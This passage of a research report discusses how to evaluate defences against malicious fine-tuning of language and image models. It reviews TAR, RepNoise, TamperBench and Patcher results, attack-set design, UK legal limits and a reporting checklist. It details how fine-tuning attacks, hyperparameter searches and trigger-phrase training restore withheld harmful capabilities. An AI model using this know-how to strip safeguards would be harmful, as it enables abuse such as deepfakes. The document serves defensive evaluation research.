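| A standard training program instead of the developers' own | Both | Attacks gave variable results | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
| A different learning-rate schedule | TAR | The attack sometimes failed | The attack restored most of the knowledge in every run |
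| Chat formatting, with answers read from the full reply | First version of TAR | About 25% accuracy before any attack | Above 45% before any attack |

The RepNoise result shows why random seeds matter. The original code didn't shuffle the training data and always chose the model's most likely next word, so repeating the test gave the same result every time. When Qi and colleagues added shuffling, the original scores fell within the range of the new ones. The first evaluation accurately recorded one possible outcome but didn't show how widely outcomes varied.

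The training curves suggest why the schedule mattered for TAR. In the attacks that often failed, very large gradients made the loss jump during the first few steps, and these updates probably damaged the model. A gentler start largely removed the jump. Although IMMA had failed when the attacker took larger steps, the TAR results mean testers can't assume that the highest learning rate is always the hardest test.

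Fine-tuning on harmless data also undid both defences. A model defended with RepNoise regained much of its harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The TAR model recovered most of the withheld knowledge after training on the material TAR's developers had used to preserve other knowledge. As with erased image concepts, the defences had apparently suppressed the ability without removing it.

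The 26 attacks were less varied than one might expect from their number. Qi and colleagues examined an earlier version of the TAR evaluation with 28 attacks. In the biology test, 20 of these used the same dataset and differed only in their settings. The headline score was an average across attacks, which can hide a serious failure against some of them. For example, if 20 of 26 attacks left accuracy at 27% and the other six raised it to 62%, the average would be about 35%. Fine-tuning with LoRA had largely broken TAR in the original evaluation, but this was not emphasized in the security claims.

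The attack set also depended partly on the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues added some attacks during development because those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. This is a good way to improve a defence, but resisting those attacks is weaker evidence that TAR would resist new ones.

### How TamperBench searches

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) automatically searches for good attack settings, separately for each pairing of a model and an attack. It tests 21 language models with published weights, including five versions of one model with added defences.

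The benchmark has nine attacks. Two train on harmless text, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA, and two do the same with harmful examples. Another trains on harmful examples in French. Three add a fixed wording to the harmful examples, which teaches the model to comply when a prompt contains that wording. The last adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt instead of the weights, much as textual inversion does.

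For each fine-tuning attack, the search works as follows:

1. The program picks a value for each setting in the table below.
2. It fine-tunes the model, then scores both its harmfulness and its general ability.
3. It uses the results so far to pick more promising settings, and continues until it has completed 40 trials.
4. It discards every trial in which general ability fell by more than 10%, and reports the most harmful result among the rest.

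| Setting | Values searched |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ |
| Training length | Six values from 16 to 1,024 steps |
| Learning-rate schedule | Constant or gradually decreasing |
| Prompt format | Three formats |
| LoRA rank, where used | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |

A simple calculation shows what 40 trials can do. If a fraction *p* of the possible settings breaks a defence, then *n* random trials find at least one of them with probability

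$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one attack setting in 20 works, 40 random trials have an 87% chance of finding at least one that does. If one in 50 works, the chance falls to 55%. A guided search should usually do better, but a defence that survives 40 trials could still fail under a rare setting.

The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. The general ability score comes from 560 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as biology and philosophy. It matters because an attack can make a model both compliant and useless. When Hossain and colleagues ignored this score, their most harmful version of one model scored 18% on the questions, down from 59%.

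A diffusion test needs a similar check, because a model that draws only distorted nudes is of little use to an attacker. There is no equally simple measure for pictures, so a tester would probably have to combine a detector for the withheld concept with scores for picture quality and for how well ordinary prompts still work.

The ability check compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack, so the standard is lower if the defence has already damaged the model. The published TAR model scored only about 18%, compared with about 45% for the model it came from. A 10% drop from 18% is 1.8 percentage points, barely more than the standard error of 1.6 points for 560 questions, so chance could decide whether an attack on TAR passes the check.

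The search also optimises only for harmfulness and applies the ability check afterwards, so it may use many of its 40 trials on settings that ruin the model. A search that used both scores from the start might find stronger attacks with the same amount of computing.

### What the search found, and how much it added

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack passed the ability check and scored above 0.74 for harmfulness. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90.

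Most defences made little difference. CRL trains a model to represent harmful prompts alike so that it can't give detailed answers. The CRL model scored 0.87 under its worst attack, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. It did somewhat better against harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 compared with the undefended model's 0.35. The published TAR model lowered the worst score by 0.12, but with the large loss of general ability described above.

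An abstract of *TamperBench* on the website of FAR.AI, a research organisation whose staff helped write the paper, is more favourable. It names Triplet, which seems to be the method the published paper calls CRL, as a leading defence. Stronger attacks may explain the change, since the published attacks use 1,350 training examples, while one appendix describes an attack with 64 as the default. Hossain and colleagues don't discuss the change.

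The benchmark paper also reports no direct comparison between searched and fixed settings, so it can't show how much the search added. The closest comparison is an experiment with harmful LoRA fine-tuning. Letting the search choose among more optimizers did not strengthen the attacks, but increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70. This fits the ResAlign results, in which varied data helped the defence far more than varied settings.

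In the main benchmark, however, each fine-tuning attack uses one fixed set of examples, so the search's 40 trials cover the hyperparameters well but hardly vary the data. Copying this design for diffusion models would leave out the choice of pictures and captions, which has reversed the ranking of erasure methods and greatly weakened IMMA.

Settings for the attack on prompt representations were not searched, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. The attack was fairly weak against the larger models, but it was compared with attacks that were given 40 trials each. A textual inversion test with one fixed recipe would be at the same disadvantage when compared with a LoRA attack whose settings were searched.

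Another experiment shows how much the attacker's resources matter. Hossain and colleagues weakened the LoRA attack by limiting it to 64 steps and using only 2% harmful data, then tuned two defences against the strongest version of it they could find. They then searched for new attacks on the tuned models. One defence, Booster, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under the weak attack. Under the full-strength attack, no version of either defence brought the score below 0.82. Booster's protection survived the new search, but it applied only to attackers with very little harmful data and training time.

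### What longer simulated attacks bought

A defender can also simulate stronger attacks during training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces Patcher, a defence that reduces the computation needed to simulate long attacks. Patcher runs longer simulations and reuses the results, whereas CLAMP tries to limit attacks longer than those it simulates.

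Patcher first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps. The total change in the weights is the attack vector, *δ*. For the next 1,000 defence steps, the program trains the model to answer safely both as it stands and with *δ* added to its weights:

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

*L*_safe is low when the model gives safe answers, and *α* is 0.5 in the main tests. The program then computes a new attack vector and repeats the process 15 times. Because the program reuses each vector for many defence steps, training takes only a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

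The standard test attack lasts 2,000 steps and mixes 200 harmful examples with 800 harmless maths problems. Simulating attacks of 50 steps gave little protection against it. Protection improved quickly as the simulated attacks lengthened to 300 steps, then levelled off.

The paper offers a theoretical reason for the improvement. Let *σ* be the relative error in the gradient that the defender trains on. If *T*_train and *T*_test are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, then for a small learning rate *η* the error is at most about

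$$\eta\, a\, T_{\text{test}} + \eta\, b\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})$$

Here *a* is a limit on the curvature of the attacker's loss, and *b* is the limit on the curvature of the defender's loss multiplied by a limit on the ratio of the attacker's gradient to the defender's. Longer simulations shrink the second term, but going from 50 to 300 steps narrows the gap to a 2,000-step attack by only 13%, from 1,950 steps to 1,700, and leaves the first term unchanged. The formula supports the direction of the result but doesn't explain why protection improved so sharply.

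The other tests show what the longer simulations did *not* buy. The table gives the share of harmful answers after the attack, averaged over three sets of test prompts. The comparison model had ordinary safety training without simulated attacks:

| Test attack | Ordinary safety training | Patcher | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.1% | 20.9% | 59% |
| Harmful examples from a second collection | 55.6% | 34.6% | 38% |
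| Harmful examples from a third collection | 57.5% | 48.1% | 16% |
| General instructions instead of maths problems | 48.8% | 42.8% | 12% |
| Programming tasks instead of maths problems | 48.7% | 36.2% | 26% |
| All harmless data first, then harmful data | 44.5% | 30.8% | 31% |
| All harmful data first, then harmless data | 30.2% | 21.9% | 27% |
| Learning rate doubled | 57.3% | 44.7% | 22% |
| Learning rate five times higher | 79.9% | 64.4% | 19% |

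Patcher helped in every row, but each change reduced its advantage. Most surprisingly, Patcher's rate doubled when general instructions replaced the maths problems, even though the new data were also harmless and the comparison model became slightly less harmful. A generally stronger attack would have raised both rates, so this looks like attacker mismatch. In an image test, it may be worth varying the harmless pictures that an attacker mixes in as much as the forbidden ones.

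The two tests with separated data show that order also matters. Both use 1,600 steps on harmless data and 400 on harmful data, but both models were more harmful when the harmful data came last. A tester who always shuffles the data, or always ends with the harmless part, would miss this.

The LoRA tests provide some of the evidence on fixed settings that TamperBench lacks. At rank 32 and the standard learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the attack produced harmful answers in 1.3% of cases on the comparison model and 0.7% with Patcher. At five times that learning rate, the figures were 67.5% and 61.0%. A tester who tried only the first setting could have concluded that LoRA posed no threat, when the attack had failed to train the model. Testing one more learning rate was enough to correct this mistake, without an elaborate search.

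The 59% reduction is also uncertain because it depends on which language model graded the answers. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports that Patcher still comes out ahead under the standard attack with four other graders, but the average reduction is only 22% to 27%. Results for pictures could likewise depend on the nudity detector or similarity measure used, so at least the strongest attacks are worth rescoring with a second measure.

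### Scoring the whole attack

A search also needs a rule for when to score each attack. TamperBench scores a trial at its end but searches over the training length. Another option is to save the model at several points and measure the area under the curve. If *s(t)* is the attacker's score after *t* steps and the attack lasts *T* steps, the average height of the curve is

$$A = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T s(t)\,dt$$

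In a made-up example, two defended models both end at a score of 0.6 after 1,000 steps. The first reaches 0.6 almost immediately, while the second stays at zero for 900 steps and then jumps to 0.6. The areas under their score curves are about 0.60 and 0.06. The second model's smaller area reflects how much longer the attack took, which matters if the realistic aim is to make attacks take more effort. Li and colleagues (2026) used a rough version of this measure by averaging the SGR over five points in training.

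The area under the curve is less suitable as the only measure for a deliberate attacker, who can save the model regularly and keep the best copy. A final score could miss an early peak like the one Kim and colleagues found with small sets of Pokémon pictures, and an average would understate it. The highest score along the curve shows what the attacker could obtain, and the area shows how long the defence delayed the attack.

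Both measures depend on where the tester places the checkpoints. If a concept returns within the first 20 steps of a 2,000-step attack, scoring every 500 steps would miss the early rise. Steps are also a poor scale for comparing methods, because one step of full fine-tuning changes far more of the model than one step of textual inversion. Plotting the score against computing time would make the methods' curves easier to compare.

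## Choosing, running and reporting a representative attack set

The language-model evaluations show how to search for a strong attack, but testers of image models must first choose which pictures, methods and budgets to search over. The most useful evidence for this choice comes from websites where people share their fine-tuned models.

### What people fine-tune in practice

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted fine-tuned models on Hugging Face and Civitai, two large sharing sites. On Civitai, they found 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity", almost all meant for making realistic pictures of identifiable people. They also looked at model descriptions, site guidance and tutorials to see what it takes to make such a model:

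| Part of the attack | What Hawkins and colleagues found | What it suggests for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 80% of the celebrity models had a LoRA tag | Give LoRA the most runs |
| Number of pictures | 20 to 30 in the site's guidance for Flux; around 200 for some of the most popular models | Test a small set and a large one |
| Time and hardware | As little as 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory | Allow the attacker many attempts |
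| Base model | Both Stable Diffusion and Flux | Test an older and a newer design |

The 15-minute figure comes from a video tutorial, so it is probably optimistic. But even if a run takes an hour, an attacker with one GPU can try 48 configurations in a weekend, or 192 at 15 minutes each. A test that gives the attacker one attempt is therefore unrealistic.

Published attack sets look small by comparison. The 20 pictures used against IMMA's erased styles and objects are at the bottom of the practical range, and the four portraits in the *Anti-DreamBooth* protocol are well below it. Someone who collects 30 photographs of a person will probably include some without protective noise, which weakens the protection considerably.

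The old base models used in most of the research are less of a problem than they might seem, because people were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 about three million times a month at the time of the study, compared with 1.1 million for Flux.1 [dev]. But Flux was quickly becoming more popular. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux was released, and by December 44% of the new Flux adapters in the Civitai sample depicted real people. These counts are almost two years old, so a tester should check current downloads before choosing a base model.

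Experience also varies a lot. The celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts, about half of which had uploaded a single model, while one had uploaded 975. A beginner may well run a public script unchanged, but someone who has made hundreds of models will know which settings to adjust when the first run fails.

Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 of the more popular Stable Diffusion and Flux models based on their names and descriptions. About 90% of the Stable Diffusion models and 69% of the Flux models had no label for real people or sexual content. The true share of harmless models is probably lower, because makers have reason to keep a sexual purpose out of the title. Still, harmless fine-tuning is clearly common enough to need its own place in the attack set.

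This evidence has two gaps. People upload the results of runs they were happy with, so the sites don't show how many runs failed. Most of these people were also not trying to get past a defence, so their choices show what attackers would start with, but not what they would try next against an immunized model.

### No standard to follow

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the field has no standard procedure for testing how well a published model withstands tampering, including fine-tuning and other changes to its weights. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported pre-release tests with fine-tuning attacks. Two recent toolkits, one by Hossain and colleagues, help with testing language models, but they don't remove the tests' sensitivity to hyperparameters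 or cover the full variety of attacks.

Diffusion models don't seem to have an accepted standard either. Researchers mostly reuse materials from earlier papers, such as the I2P prompts, the *Anti-DreamBooth* portraits and the Diffusers scripts. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but it also lets developers tune their defences to tests they know in advance.

A standard would be hard to write at the moment. Casper and colleagues point out that testing every attack would take far too many resources, and that nobody yet knows which configurations a test needs and which are redundant. Choosing an attack set is therefore a matter of judgement, and testers can at best give reasons for their choice.

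### Criteria for choosing the attacks

The tester should first write down the threat and the attacker's resources. For example, the attacker might want to imitate one living illustrator and have 30 to 200 of her pictures, a 24 GB graphics card, public training software and a weekend. No safeguard is likely to survive unlimited fine-tuning, so a claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" should specify the attacker's resources. Writing them down in advance also stops the tester from later dismissing a successful attack as requiring too many resources.

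Evaluators should also define success in advance. Li and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who wants to do about as well on the immunized model as on the original. This relative standard works for a painter's style, where the undefended baseline shows what a good imitation looks like. For sexual content, a publisher may prefer an absolute limit on the rate of inappropriate outputs, because halving a very high rate can still leave it unacceptable.

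Somebody other than the defender should collect at least part of the data and withhold it until the defence is finished. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report defences withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but they knew of no defence that had withstood more than several hundred fine-tuning steps in tests by other people. Most of that evidence concerns language models, but developers of image defences have the same freedom to pick favourable tests.

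The data should include several sources, caption styles and distances from the withheld concept. Two harmless datasets were enough to reverse the ranking of ESD and AdvUnlearn, and captions without the artist's name removed more than half of IMMA's protection. A sensible minimum is two independent collections of the withheld concept, each with captions that name it and captions that only describe it. At least one should contain real pictures, because generated images may share quirks with the defender's data.

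A short pilot on the undefended baseline can establish a workable range of settings for each method. The pilot should rule out only settings that don't work at all, because the settings that work best on the baseline may not be the strongest against the defence. The learning rate that weakened IMMA most, for example, brought the attacker almost no gain on the baseline. The search for the strongest attack therefore has to take place on the defended model.

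At least one attack method should be absent from the defence's training. The attack configuration simulated in that training is still worth running once, because the difference between its result and the others shows how much the protection depends on the defender guessing the attack correctly. If the defence fails even against the simulated configuration, the tester can skip the remaining runs.

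To test an erasure or immunization method on an unfamiliar base model, the tester has to apply the published recipe to that model without retuning the recipe, and check whether the method still works. To test protected pictures, the tester only has to fine-tune a model that the artist's tool never used.

The attack set needs harmless and mixed data as well as harmful data. Mixed data represents both careless hobbyists and attackers who have only a few good pictures of the withheld concept.

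Each configuration needs several random seeds, and three is the bare minimum. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the value estimated from three runs. With ten runs, the range shrinks to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. Three seeds are reasonable for a first pass, but the strongest attacks should get at least ten because their results matter most.

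A tester may also want to include changes other than fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list merging models, pruning (removing some of the weights) and quantization (storing weights with fewer digits) among the changes that can weaken a model's safety. Merging deserves particular attention for image models because people already share many adapters. If the test leaves these changes out, its conclusion should cover only fine-tuning.

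### Average risk and the worst case

Let *s(a)* be the attacker's score with configuration *a*, and let *q(a)* be the share of users who run that configuration. The average risk and the worst case within a budget *B* are then

$$R_{\text{average}} = \sum_a q(a)\,s(a), \qquad R_{\text{worst}}(B) = \max_{a\,:\,\text{cost}(a)\le B} s(a)$$

The average, which suits the risk from ordinary users, depends on the weights *q(a)*. Suppose LoRA raises a model's inappropriate rate to 5% and every other method raises it to 15%. If 80% of users choose LoRA, the average is 7%. A tester who split the runs evenly between LoRA and the other methods combined, then took the plain mean, would report 10%.

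The weights also depend on whether the tester counts people or models. In the celebrity study, about half of the accounts had uploaded only one model, and these accounted for just 4% of all the models. An average per person therefore mostly reflects occasional users, while an average per model mostly reflects prolific ones. Either can be reasonable, as long as the tester says which was used.

For deliberate attackers, the worst case is the better guide, partly because attackers can share their models. Visitors to the sharing sites had downloaded the celebrity models almost 15 million times, or about 430 times per model. Most people who use such a model never have to train one, so if a single skilled attacker succeeds and shares the result, it hardly matters that other attackers failed.

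No test can measure the worst case directly. The strongest attack a tester finds gives only a lower bound on it, because some untried configuration might do better. A longer search can raise this bound but never lower it. If a paper reports that its strongest attack reached a certain score, attackers can do at least that well, provided the score is sound. A detector that flags harmless pictures, for example, could make an attack look stronger than it was.

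### What 20 failed attacks can show

A tester can say more about how *common* successful attacks are, provided that the attacks are a random sample. The chance that *n* random attacks all fail is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share that would succeed. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If all 20 attacks fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 14%, because a higher rate would produce 20 failures in a row less than one time in 20. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. If one of the 20 attacks succeeds, the bound rises to about 22%.

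A bound of 14% gives little assurance against an attacker who can keep trying. If 14% of attacks work, an attacker who draws ten of them at random has a 78% chance of at least one success. At 15 minutes each, the ten attacks take two and a half hours.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled from. If all 20 attacks used LoRA, it doesn't cover textual inversion. The draws must also be independent, so three seeds of one configuration don't count as three random attacks. For claims about new data, 20 attacks that share four datasets amount to only four draws, and the bound for four failed attacks is 53%. To make a claim about pictures in general, a tester should collect a fresh dataset for every draw, though this is usually the most tedious part of the work.

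To sample like this, the tester has to define the distribution explicitly. For example, they could choose LoRA with 80% probability, pick a learning rate between one-third and ten times the method's default, and use between 20 and 200 pictures. Other testers could disagree with these numbers, but they would know what the 14% refers to.

### A worked design

Suppose a publisher wants to stop a model from imitating one illustrator who has agreed to the test and supplied her work. The tester prepares four datasets of 30 pictures each, so that differences in size don't confuse the results:

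- Dataset A contains scans of her work, with captions that name her.
- Dataset B contains other scans of her work, with captions that describe the pictures without naming her.
- Dataset C contains six of her pictures and 24 by other people.
- Dataset D contains only work by a different illustrator with a similar style.

The tester then picks three methods (LoRA, full fine-tuning and textual inversion), four learning rates and three training lengths. The learning rates are one-third, one, three and ten times each method's default, and the training lengths are one-half, one and two times the default.

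Running every combination takes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 settings, or 432 runs with three seeds. The undefended baseline needs the same runs, which makes 864. At 15 minutes each, they would occupy one graphics card for nine days, not counting the time to generate and score pictures. A company could easily do this, but it might be too much for a student comparing five defences.

A pairwise design is much cheaper. It includes every *pair* of choices at least once, such as dataset B with textual inversion or full fine-tuning with the highest learning rate. Since there are 16 pairs of a dataset and a learning rate, it needs at least 16 settings, and 16 turn out to be enough:

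| Dataset | A third of the default rate | Default rate | Three times the default | Ten times the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | LoRA, half length | Full, default length | Textual inversion, double length | LoRA, default length |
| B | Full, double length | LoRA, default length | LoRA, half length | Textual inversion, default length |
| C | Textual inversion, default length | LoRA, double length | LoRA, default length | Full, half length |
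| D | LoRA, default length | Textual inversion, half length | Full, default length | LoRA, double length |

With three seeds, this comes to 48 runs. LoRA fills half the table because it is the most common method in practice. The other two methods each appear once with each dataset and once at each learning rate.

The 16 settings cover only a third of the 48 combinations of dataset, method and learning rate, so they can miss an attack that works only with a particular combination of all three. For example, the table never combines dataset B with LoRA at ten times the default rate. Nameless captions and a higher learning rate each weakened IMMA, so that combination may well be one of the strongest attacks. Also, if textual inversion does badly at the highest rate, you can't tell from the table whether the rate or dataset B was responsible.

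The full design also matches each attack with a harmless run on dataset D. In the pairwise design, no run on D has the same method, learning rate and length as a run on another dataset. Matching the 12 settings on each of datasets A, B and C takes 36 more runs, for a total of 84. Including the baseline doubles this to 168 runs, or 42 hours.

If the learning rate stays constant, one double-length run can supply the results for all three training lengths, because the model can be saved when it reaches each of the two shorter ones. This cuts the full design from 432 training runs to 144, only three times as many as the pairwise design. It doesn't work if the learning rate falls during training, because a run's planned length then affects its learning rate from early on.

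A pairwise design works best as the first of two stages. In the second, the tester tries variations on the strongest attacks, including combinations that the table left out and larger sets of up to 200 pictures. The tester then reruns the strongest attack with about ten new seeds, because the top configuration among many noisy results has often been somewhat lucky, and its average will probably fall. But an attacker can keep the result of a lucky run, so the best single result is worth reporting next to the new average.

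The sampling bound doesn't apply to either stage, because the tester chose the settings deliberately. To estimate how common successful attacks are, the tester needs a separate random sample.

### When the law rules out the direct test

For some content, a tester can't lawfully collect the training pictures or generate the output. The UK has several recent rules on this, and an experiment that looks ordinary can easily break them.

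Sexual images of children are the clearest case. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that creating, possessing or distributing them is illegal, including when they are AI-generated. Switching to drawings doesn't avoid the problem, because obviously artificial or cartoon-like pictures can be illegal under a separate 2009 law, as a lawyer explains in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

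Since 6 February 2026, it has also been a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*. A test that fine-tunes a model on both a real person's face and nudity could therefore produce illegal images even if every training image was lawful.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the law on pictures to cover the tools that make them. One offence, in force since 29 June 2026, covers making, adapting or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images of a person. It is a defence to have taken all reasonable steps to prevent the tool being used without that person's consent. Keeping an attacked model on an isolated machine and deleting it after scoring would presumably help, but a tester should take legal advice before relying on that.

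A second offence covers tools made or adapted for creating sexual images of children, including possession of them, and carries a maximum sentence of five years. The official text still marked it as not yet in force in August 2026. The factsheet says the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose. But a tester who fine-tuned a model to find out whether it could produce such images would be doing much the same thing technically. The offence's defences cover crime prevention and investigation, the intelligence services and the communications regulator, Ofcom, but don't mention academic research.

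The act separately gives ministers the power to permit relevant organisations to possess these tools for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what a model can do. The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible authorised testers. The plan that Hanson (2025) described to Parliament in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* also covered extreme pornography and intimate images without consent. The power doesn't authorise anyone by itself, so a tester needs to confirm that ministers have granted permission and that it covers the planned work.

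Everyone else has to use lawful stand-ins, which leave gaps in the evidence:

| Withheld content | Lawful stand-in | What the stand-in can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A private person's likeness | Photographs of volunteers who have agreed to the test | Whether the defence holds against photographs scraped from many places |
| A living artist's style | Work by an artist who has given permission, or by one whose copyright has expired | How the defence treats other artists, especially if the model already knows the stand-in well |
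| Intimate images of real people | One test of likeness with clothed volunteers and a separate test of nudity with licensed adult pictures | Whether an attacker can combine the two |
| Sexual images of children | A harmless object or cartoon character, withheld with the same defence | Whether this content itself would return, or how much data that would take |

The last gap, between a stand-in and the concept it represents, is the most serious. A defence that keeps a cartoon character out of a model may do much worse on a concept that shares more with permitted content. Tests with a stand-in can show that a method can work, or give a strong warning if it fails, but they do not replace a test of the real concept by an authorised organisation. A publisher could send its model to such an organisation and receive only the scores, so that nobody else has to handle the material.

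### A reporting checklist

A reader should be able to rerun the attacks and judge how far the results extend. The following items cover most of what was missing from the evaluations in earlier sections:

- **Threat and budget:** who the attacker is, what counts as success, and the limits on pictures, computing time and attempts.
- **Data:** where the pictures came from, how many there were, who wrote the captions, and any editing or filtering. For mixed data, give the number of harmful pictures and how many training steps used them.
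- **Training:** the method, the layers it changed, the software version and every hyperparameter, including those left at their defaults.
- **Starting weights:** the exact version of the base model, the defence applied to it, and any changes before fine-tuning.
- **Simulated attacker:** its data and settings in a table beside those of the test attacks, so that readers can see which parts were unfamiliar to the defence.
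- **Baseline:** the actual scores of the defended and undefended models, as well as any ratio between them.
- **Harmless runs:** how well the model learned its new subject, and whether the withheld concept came back.
- **Variation:** the number of seeds, the result of each run and the points in training at which the tester scored the model.
- **Scoring:** the detector or similarity measure, its threshold, the test prompts and the number of pictures, with a second measure for the strongest attacks.
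- **Search:** how many configurations the tester tried, how they chose them, and which ones they discarded and why.
- **Average:** the weights behind it and the population they describe. A sampling bound also needs the distribution and the number of independent draws.
- **Worst case:** the strongest attack found and its cost, described as a lower bound.
- **Omissions:** attacks that the tester left out because of cost, law or ethics, and the stand-ins used for them.

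Testers should keep the attacked models private. Other researchers can check a result from the settings and scores, and publishing a model that has regained the withheld content would give attackers what the defence was meant to keep from them. If the strongest attack works against a defence that people already rely on, testers should tell the defence's developers before publishing, as Hönig and colleagues did with Glaze.
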